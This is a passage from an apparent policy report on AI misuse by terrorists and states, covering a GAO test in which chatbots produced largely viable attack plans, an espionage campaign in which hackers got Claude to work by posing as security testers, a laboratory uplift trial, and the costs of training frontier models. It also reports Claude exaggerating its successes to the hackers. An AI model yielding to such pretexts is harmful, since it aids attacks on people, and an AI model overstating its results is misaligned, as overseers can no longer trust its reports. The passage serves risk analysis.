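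GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts told GAO the explosives would have detonated and the grid attack would have had an effect. The plans still contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match the event the attack was meant to disrupt.

Anthropic objected that GAO had not shown that AI was better than an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's objection is strong, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI later reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and said that it generally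 refused more of them, but nobody outside the company had checked this. The test is therefore good evidence that a patient user could get past the safeguards of spring 2026, but it tells us little about how much he would gain by doing so.

The most sophisticated known misuse was apparently by a state. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese government, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. The hackers had pretended to be security staff running a legitimate test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important points. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little detail for anyone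 to check its account.

Boko Haram and the hackers both used finished commercial models, so a limit on training compute would not have stopped them. However, neither was trying to cause a catastrophe. Boko Haram wanted to win battles, and the hackers wanted information.

Researchers who study terrorism mostly expect AI to improve existing methods. Graig Klein of Leiden University told Modern Ghana that AI was a "force multiplier" and less likely to produce new kinds of attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the US Military Academy, argues that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, easy to get and reliable. Broekaret and Clarke, who study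 Islamic State, warn against "narratives of pandemonium", although they have no doubt that violent extremists will misuse AI.

Juelich thinks such assessments have underestimated both how much terrorists use AI and what they use it for. She and her colleagues at Cambridge were right about Boko Haram, whose use of AI went well beyond what researchers could see online. But her findings are compatible with the forecast of gradual improvement, since everything her interviewees described improved on something Boko Haram already did.

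Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. The paper treats a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as credible, and asks which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one. It makes nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen, worded so that events could prove them wrong. Such forecasts are rare in the debate about malicious actors, where people on each side can usually reconcile another year without a major attack with their own view.

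### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

The strongest experiment on the skill barrier is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. They randomly chose who could use AI models and who had to rely on the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory, so the trial tested practical skill as well as knowledge.

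AI made no clear difference to the main result. Among the people who could use it, 5.2 per cent (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) of those who could not.

Such small numbers can't rule out a sizeable effect. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI and five without it, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues combined these results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62.

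In the same period, Anthropic estimated that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success. A doubling is within the trial's range and a tripling is just outside it, but Anthropic was measuring different things, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Nineteen out of twenty beginners in the trial failed with or without AI, which suggests that good answers from a model were not enough in 2025 to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

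Models have improved a great deal since, and by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models. The volunteers in the earlier trial also had a few weeks and no strong reason to persist, while a group like Aum would have had years. But the volunteers had a working laboratory and the right materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

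### What the absence of a catastrophe can tell us

No malicious group outside government has caused a catastrophe since 1945. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 3.7 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of going 80 years without one. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates of the danger, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is 1 per cent a year or 0.001 per cent.

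The historical record also doesn't show whether the world has been safe because few groups wanted to cause a catastrophe or because those that did lacked the means. Suppose ten groups try every year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent. It is also about 0.1 per cent if only one group tries every hundred years, with a one in ten chance of success. In both cases, the chance of 80 years without a success is about 92 per cent.

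If AI raised every group's chance of success to one in five, the yearly risk would be 89 per cent in the world with ten attempts a year and 0.2 per cent in the world with one attempt a century. People who disagree about how many others want a catastrophe can therefore accept the same history and the same forecast of AI's abilities, and still reach very different conclusions about the danger.

Failed attempts help separate the two explanations, because a group that tries and fails has shown it had the will. Aum and RISE are the usual examples, and researchers have found far fewer than ten serious attempts a year. This suggests that the will is rare, at least among people able to organise a group. But the count probably misses some who have the will, because police may stop a plot before anyone learns its purpose, and people seldom attempt what they believe to be impossible. Kallenborn and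 Ackerman add that failures may be a poor guide to what a successful attempt would look like.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". They argue that analysts of frontier AI can't list every possible catastrophe, let alone give each a probability, and they recommend developing detailed scenarios to fill the gaps. Scenarios can reveal dangers that have no precedent, but they are less useful for estimating how many people would want to carry them out, because it is easy to write a vivid story about a fanatic however few or many such people exist.

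How terrorists use the means they already have is more informative. Most attackers could kill more people than they do, using methods that have been public for decades. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) think the jihadist movement is now too divided to carry out another operation as sophisticated as September 11, but that doesn't explain why simpler attacks are so uncommon. A shortage of willing people, along with police work, probably explains much of it.

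Boko Haram is a partial exception, because it has the will to kill and some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties. But the group had so far used AI only for guns, bombs and tactics. If CTC Sentinel is right that terrorists choose what is cheap and reliable, the group may have done so because bombs work and biological weapons have mostly failed. Terrorists might choose differently if AI made a biological weapon as dependable as a bomb.

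## What training a frontier model takes in money, chips, electricity and people

Only large companies and a few rich states can currently train a frontier model. The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Repeating that run would cost $500 million to about $1 billion in computing time alone. It would also take more than 100,000 specialised chips, as much electricity as a small city uses, and staff who know how to train such a model. An actor with enough money may still lack the chips, electricity or staff.

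### One training run, step by step

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give its top speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At about 40 per cent of top speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

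Dividing the total by this speed gives 1.25 × 10¹² seconds of work for one H100, which is about 350 million hours, or nearly 40,000 years. To finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, a developer would need about 145,000 H100s.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling also need electricity. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip and about 200 megawatts (MW) for all the chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $700 million.

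The same steps give the cost of repeating GPT-4's training on H100s. GPT-4 was the best model of early 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the table rounds down.

| Step | Grok 4 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second | 350 million | 14 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 145,000 | 5,800 |
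| Power, at 1.4 kilowatts a chip | 200 MW | 8 MW |
| Rent, at $2 a chip-hour | $700 million | $28 million |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older chips, so $28 million isn't what it paid.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million chip-hours and $490 million. This implies that each chip ran at about 57 per cent of the top speed given above, which is high. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower memory and connections. At 25 per cent, Grok 4's run would have taken about 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies on xAI's often vague public statements. Even if the true cost were half or double $700 million, very few actors could afford it.

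The price of $2 an hour was reasonable in 2025 but is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 and a typical advertised price, in mid-October 2026, of $3.53. Grok 4's run would cost about $950 million at the first price and $1.2 billion at the second. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a 40 per cent rise in H100 rental prices as customers competed for too few chips.

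Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices it assumes. The difficulty is getting so much power to one place.

A developer with fewer chips could run them for longer. With 14,500 chips, the same run would take 1,000 days. But chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later with better ones could finish first. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate how long a training run can usefully be. A malicious group would face the same trade-off even if it had no interest in profit, and it would also have to avoid discovery for nearly three years.

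### What the rental price leaves out

The $700 million pays for a single successful run. It doesn't cover failed runs, research, salaries or data.

The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they sold shares to the public. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. If a developer spent $700 million on a final run and kept to similar proportions, its total computing bill would be about $3 billion to $7 billion, excluding salaries.

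A malicious actor might need much less research, because the leading companies have already found out what works. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to learn from publications, rumours and the leaders' models, and therefore to spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

The Chinese companies' budgets still suggest that a dangerous model could cost less than Grok 4 did. Each company spent less than a third of $700 million on all its research computing over about a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, only six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since the period it disclosed, but it started with far less money than the leading American companies.

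An actor who can't rent chips has to buy them, which costs much more at the start. Epoch AI puts the cost of Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, to cost $58 billion for the equivalent of 1.8 million once it is complete, or about $32,000 each. At those prices, a site with the equivalent of 145,000 H100s would cost roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. The owner could reuse it for later training runs but would need all the money first.

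The newest models may have taken more compute than Grok 4, but no developer or research institute appears to have published a figure for a closed frontier model of 2026. In September, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what is "probably Mythos 5".

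The first guess assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months, which would cost about $900 million at $2 an hour per chip. That is not much more than Grok 4's run cost, because the guess also assumes less precise arithmetic, which doubles each chip's speed. The guess is based on the hardware a leading company could have used, not on knowledge of the models.

### The few companies that make AI chips

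Money is useful only if somebody will sell or rent out the chips, and several steps in their supply chain have only one or a few suppliers.

The first is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest patterns on silicon. No other company makes these machines, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). ASML's customers include TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but other companies design them. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

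An AI chip also needs very fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both fast memory and advanced packaging in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A newcomer who wanted to have AI chips made would have to compete with these customers for memory.

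China shows how hard it is to replace this supply chain. US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and memory, so it relies increasingly on the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. If one of the world's largest industrial powers has this much trouble, a terrorist group could not make its own chips.

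However, a small share of world production can still be enough for one very large run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the chips in Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, are equivalent to 81,000 H100s. On paper, they could train Grok 4 in about six months. It would probably take longer in practice, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. Export controls therefore limit how many large models China can train, and how quickly, but they don't stop the country from training one.

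### Who owns the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

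An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large machines it counted, and China 15 per cent. It grouped machines by the country they stood in, whereas Epoch AI counts chips by owner. It also found that companies' share of computing power had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, leaving less than 20 per cent for the public sector. Most governments that wanted to train a frontier model would therefore need a company's help or have to seize its data centres.

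Most public figures on AI computing power come from Epoch AI, which works them out from company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. An error in its methods would affect nearly all of these figures.

A developer can train a frontier model without owning the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI's rented capacity grew from 200 MW at the end of 2023 to about 1,900 MW two years later. A malicious actor with enough money could in principle rent chips too, if they could hide their purpose from the cloud company.

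The world has enough chips for many such runs. Stanford HAI puts the total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so a run like Grok 4's would occupy less than 1 per cent of them for 100 days. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers. But a malicious actor would struggle to find 145,000 chips in one place, linked by a fast network and owned by someone willing to rent them to him.

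### Sites, electricity and cooling

In November 2026 New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, was the largest AI data centre by power, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Colossus 2 had ranked first in early September. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of these three sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calls Colossus 2 the largest, apparently because it ranks sites by computing power rather than electricity.

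Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has enough chips for nearly five training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. In September 2024 the largest site in the world, xAI's Colossus 1, had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s and could not have finished one such run in 100 days. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should exceed 2,200 MW in 2028.

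Getting enough electricity can delay these projects even when the owner already has the chips. Before connecting a site that uses as much power as a city, a grid company has to check that it can supply the site without causing blackouts elsewhere. It may then have to build new lines and substations, which need permits and land, and other large customers may be ahead in the queue. The site also needs transformers to reduce the voltage from the transmission lines. Factories build the largest ones to order, so a sudden rise in demand leads to long waits.

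Many companies want all this at the same time. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data centre projects of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. For the largest projects, companies plan to generate their own electricity off the grid. xAI seems to have done this to train Grok 4, since Epoch AI believes that mobile gas turbines supplied most of the power. Someone with enough money can therefore avoid the wait for a grid connection, but still needs turbines and a supply of gas.

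Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a 200 MW site has to remove that heat day and night or its chips will slow down or fail. Large cooling systems need pipes, pumps, fans and sometimes a great deal of water, and builders have to fit them to the site. Cooling can limit how much computing equipment a site can run. Epoch AI expects the completed Colossus 2 site to have power for about 1,530 MW of computing equipment but permanent cooling for only about 1,390 MW, so it may need mobile coolers as well.

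These difficulties are smaller for smaller runs. A run like GPT-4's needs only about 8 MW, which many industrial sites already have, so its owner would not have to wait for a new high-voltage line. Electricity and cooling are therefore serious obstacles to training a frontier model, but minor ones to training a model of the 2023 generation.

### Skilled people and know-how

Several rich companies have had enough chips to compete at the frontier and still fallen behind. xAI's Grok 4 used more data than any earlier model in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic,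 has explained that developers need to test their methods in smaller experiments before they pay for a large run. A company that skips this step can waste most of its compute.

xAI's sites now serve a competitor, as Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 and says that it was to use Colossus 2 from June 2026. Perhaps Anthropic could make better use of the chips, or perhaps the owner simply wanted the rent.

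Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest owners of AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks their own labs are much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. This is weaker evidence that skill is a barrier, because Microsoft's and Amazon's labs presumably use less compute too, and both companies can sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models instead of building their own.

Inflection, an American start-up, is a better example of the importance of staff. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP includes two from Inflection, so the company had access to plenty of chips. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its employees, and Inflection stopped competing with the leading AI developers.

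A malicious project would find recruiting harder than these companies did. It would need specialists whom the richest companies in the world also want, and those specialists would have to share its aim or not know about it. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, relied on scientists among its own believers. A state can recruit more easily because it can offer money, appeal to patriotism, order people to take part, or tell them that they are working on defence.

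Skill can partly replace compute, so a group that recruited good people would need fewer chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs about as well as Grok 4 on several tests, with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully. The comparison covers only some tests, but it means a small expert team may be more dangerous than a large, rich and inexperienced one.

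AI may also reduce the number of experts a project needs. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. This figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do, but it suggests that researchers are handing over more of their programming. If the same agents help outsiders, a malicious group would need fewer recruits.

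### Which malicious actors could train a model

The table compares these requirements with the money that the earlier examples of each kind of actor had. Its second and third columns cover only the rent for the chips in one run, at $2 an hour.

| Actor | Could pay for GPT-4's run ($28 million)? | Could pay for Grok 4's run ($700 million)? | Could get the chips, site and staff for Grok 4's run? |
|---|---|---|---|
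| Individual with typical wealth | No | No | No |
| Terrorist group like al-Qaeda | Only with a whole year's budget | No | No |
| Criminal group like LockBit | Yes | No | No |
| Rich cult like Aum Shinrikyo | Yes | Only by spending most of what it owned | Very unlikely |
| Sanctioned state like North Korea | Yes | Yes, from a single large theft | Unlikely, because few companies would openly sell or rent to it |
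| Leading AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Major state | Yes | Yes | Yes for the United States and China, though China has fewer and weaker chips |

Most individuals and terrorist groups cannot pay for a frontier model or build one. Compute is hardly a barrier for the leading AI companies and the two strongest states, because they can do both.

North Korea and Aum could pay for the chips but probably not build the model. The $1.5 billion that North Korea stole in February 2025 would cover the rent for a training run like Grok 4's, even at October 2026 prices. But if nobody would rent to it, it would need $5 billion to $7 billion for a site of its own, and suppliers willing to break sanctions. A run like GPT-4's is more realistic. A site with 5,800 chips would cost about $200 million to $300 million, and North Korea already has skilled programmers. Its main problem would be collecting the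 chips without being caught.

Other rich states and companies fall between these examples and the leaders. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models, built by twelve companies, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. One of the twelve was Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, so a government with money but no long history in AI can reach that level. None was a criminal or terrorist group, though the list would not include a model trained in secret.

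The table applies to general-purpose models, and a specialised one can take far less compute. For example, the revoked US order set its reporting threshold for biological models at only 10²³ operations. At October 2026 rental prices, a typical American household's wealth of $192,900 would buy about that much compute, so the price would not stop a determined individual. But a model of that size isn't necessarily dangerous, and someone would also need suitable data, the skill to train the model, and a laboratory in which to use its results.

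## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

Training a frontier model is too expensive for nearly every malicious actor today, but the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Grok 4 cost roughly $700 million to train. If published estimates of progress are right, matching it could cost $10 million within one to four years. By then the leading companies will have better models. How much protection their lead offers depends on whether a malicious actor needs the best AI system or only one that is good enough.

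### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how capabilities spread. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware prices determine how many operations, *H*(*i*), the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. If the developer has enough data, performance is *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)), where *A* represents the algorithms.

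Reaching a given AI capability gets cheaper as chips improve and algorithms need less computing power. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Because of better algorithms, the computing power needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a model to that accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

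Each improvement has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment buys a better model, which helps the largest spenders as well as the smallest.

To show how the effects combine, the paper follows a leading company, a smaller company and an individual as a dangerous "Capability X" spreads. Suppose that X would cost $10 billion to reach at the start and that this cost falls tenfold every year. The leading company spends $1 billion on training, the smaller company $10 million and the individual $100,000.

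| Year | Cost of reaching X | Who can afford it | What the leading company's $1 billion buys, at year 0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | $1 billion of training |
| 1 | $1 billion | The leading company | $10 billion |
| 3 | $10 million | The smaller company too | $1 trillion |
| 5 | $100,000 | The individual too | $100 trillion |

The individual gets X four years after the leading company, but the company can still afford 10,000 times as much compute as he can. Pilz and colleagues consider it crucial that there is a delay between the leader discovering a dangerous capability and malicious actors getting it, because society can use that time to prepare.

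Leading AI companies also spend more every year. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest spenders accounted for most of the increase. This lengthens the wait for everyone else, because a company that spends more reaches a given capability while it is still very expensive, and the cost then has further to fall before others can afford it.

The leaders' head start may not apply to small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. But Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

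### When the leaders have little more to gain

The leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a thousand times more compute could hardly improve them. When performance is this close to its limit, the performance effect almost disappears, but the access effect continues. Costs keep falling, and smaller developers catch up with the leaders.

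A practical ceiling can come much earlier. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a few commands does not need to understand rare words. Similarly, if a model could already explain every step of making a weapon as well as the best human expert, a better model might add little, since the attacker would still have to find the materials and do the laboratory work. A cheap copy of last year's model would then be almost as dangerous as the newest one.

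Nobody knows whether dangerous capabilities have such ceilings, or how close AI is to reaching them. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most uses of AI are still far from any technical limit. They also point out that a leading developer that has reached the ceiling can still run many more copies of its model than a small actor can.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

How fast the cost of a given capability falls depends mostly on algorithms, which have improved faster than hardware. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold from a study of open-model prices.

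Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a faster rate of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, then measured how fast *b* rose among leading models. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

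The result is very sensitive to *k*, and Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* for only three model families, all made by Meta. The estimate from Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall each year, while the one from Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. Their full range runs from no progress to a fiftyfold fall.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. For each of a series of scores on an index of widely used tests, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold.

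The falls for individual scores varied from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. The post's author left them out and still found a median fall of sixteenfold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic accepted this but preferred the median, and forecast roughly a thirteenfold fall over the following year for one score. Overall, the author expects a fall of about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

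Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer estimate that falls between these, with a best guess of about tenfold a year and an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Its writer calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates disagree

The threefold figure covers a different period and leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Catching up with the frontier also differs from advancing it, because a developer who is catching up already knows that the goal is possible, may know how somebody else reached it, and can train on data that stronger models have produced. MIRI's estimate measures catching up, including the effect of this kind of help. Ho and colleagues left out models trained by distillation, meaning on the outputs of a stronger model, to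 isolate the effect of a model's own training compute.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation requires access to the outputs of an existing larger model, so the sixtyfold figure is a poor guide for anyone who has to train a model without that access.

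All the estimates also rely on little data, because the leading companies seldom publish how much compute they use. And the estimates measure capability with tests that developers can prepare their models for. If newer models do better on the tests than in real use, progress looks faster than it is.

Some of the measured progress may depend on the growth of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI, the study found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

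If newer methods work the same way, developers with small budgets will benefit from them less than those with large ones, and cheap versions of a capability will arrive later than a single yearly figure suggests. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolated from them to 10²³, so the results cast doubt on the faster estimates without refuting them.

### How long a smaller actor has to wait

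Suppose a capability costs *C* dollars now, and that this cost falls by a factor *f* every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*f*ᵗ. An actor with a budget of *B* can afford it once *f*ᵗ = *C*/*B*, so the waiting time in years is

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*f*).

The table applies this formula to a $700 million training run for three budgets: $10 million, al-Qaeda's annual spending before September 2001, and the wealth of the median American household. The last two amounts were given earlier.

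| Yearly fall in cost | $30 million (al-Qaeda) | $10 million | $192,900 (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |

The household has about a fiftieth of the $10 million budget but waits only about twice as long. Uncertainty about the rate of progress affects the wait more than this difference in budget. The actor with $10 million would wait about six years at the low end of Epoch AI's range, twofold, and just over one year at the high end, fiftyfold.

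The table covers only improvements in algorithms. If the computing power available at a given price also doubled every two years, the wait at the threefold rate would fall from 3.9 years to 2.9. The recent 40 per cent rise in chip rental prices would add nearly four months to the 3.9 years.

Secrecy also makes the wait longer. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. If an outsider's methods are always a year behind the leaders', the outsider waits a year longer than the table shows.

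Experiments and failed runs also lengthen the wait. If they bring an actor's total cost to five times that of the final run, the actor has to wait about a year and a half longer when costs fall threefold a year, or about five months longer when they fall sixtyfold a year.

The rate could change if AI systems take over AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could make algorithmic progress even faster, because improving algorithms is mostly intellectual work that AI may learn to do fairly early. But if the largest gains come only with more compute, progress by automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might soon slow down.

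### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models allow a partial check on these calculations, because most of their developers have less compute than the leading American companies. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them on an index that combines many tests, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

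The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar lag in hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

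The gap between open-weight and closed models may not have kept shrinking, since Epoch AI's figure for October 2026 was six to seven months. AISI also warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

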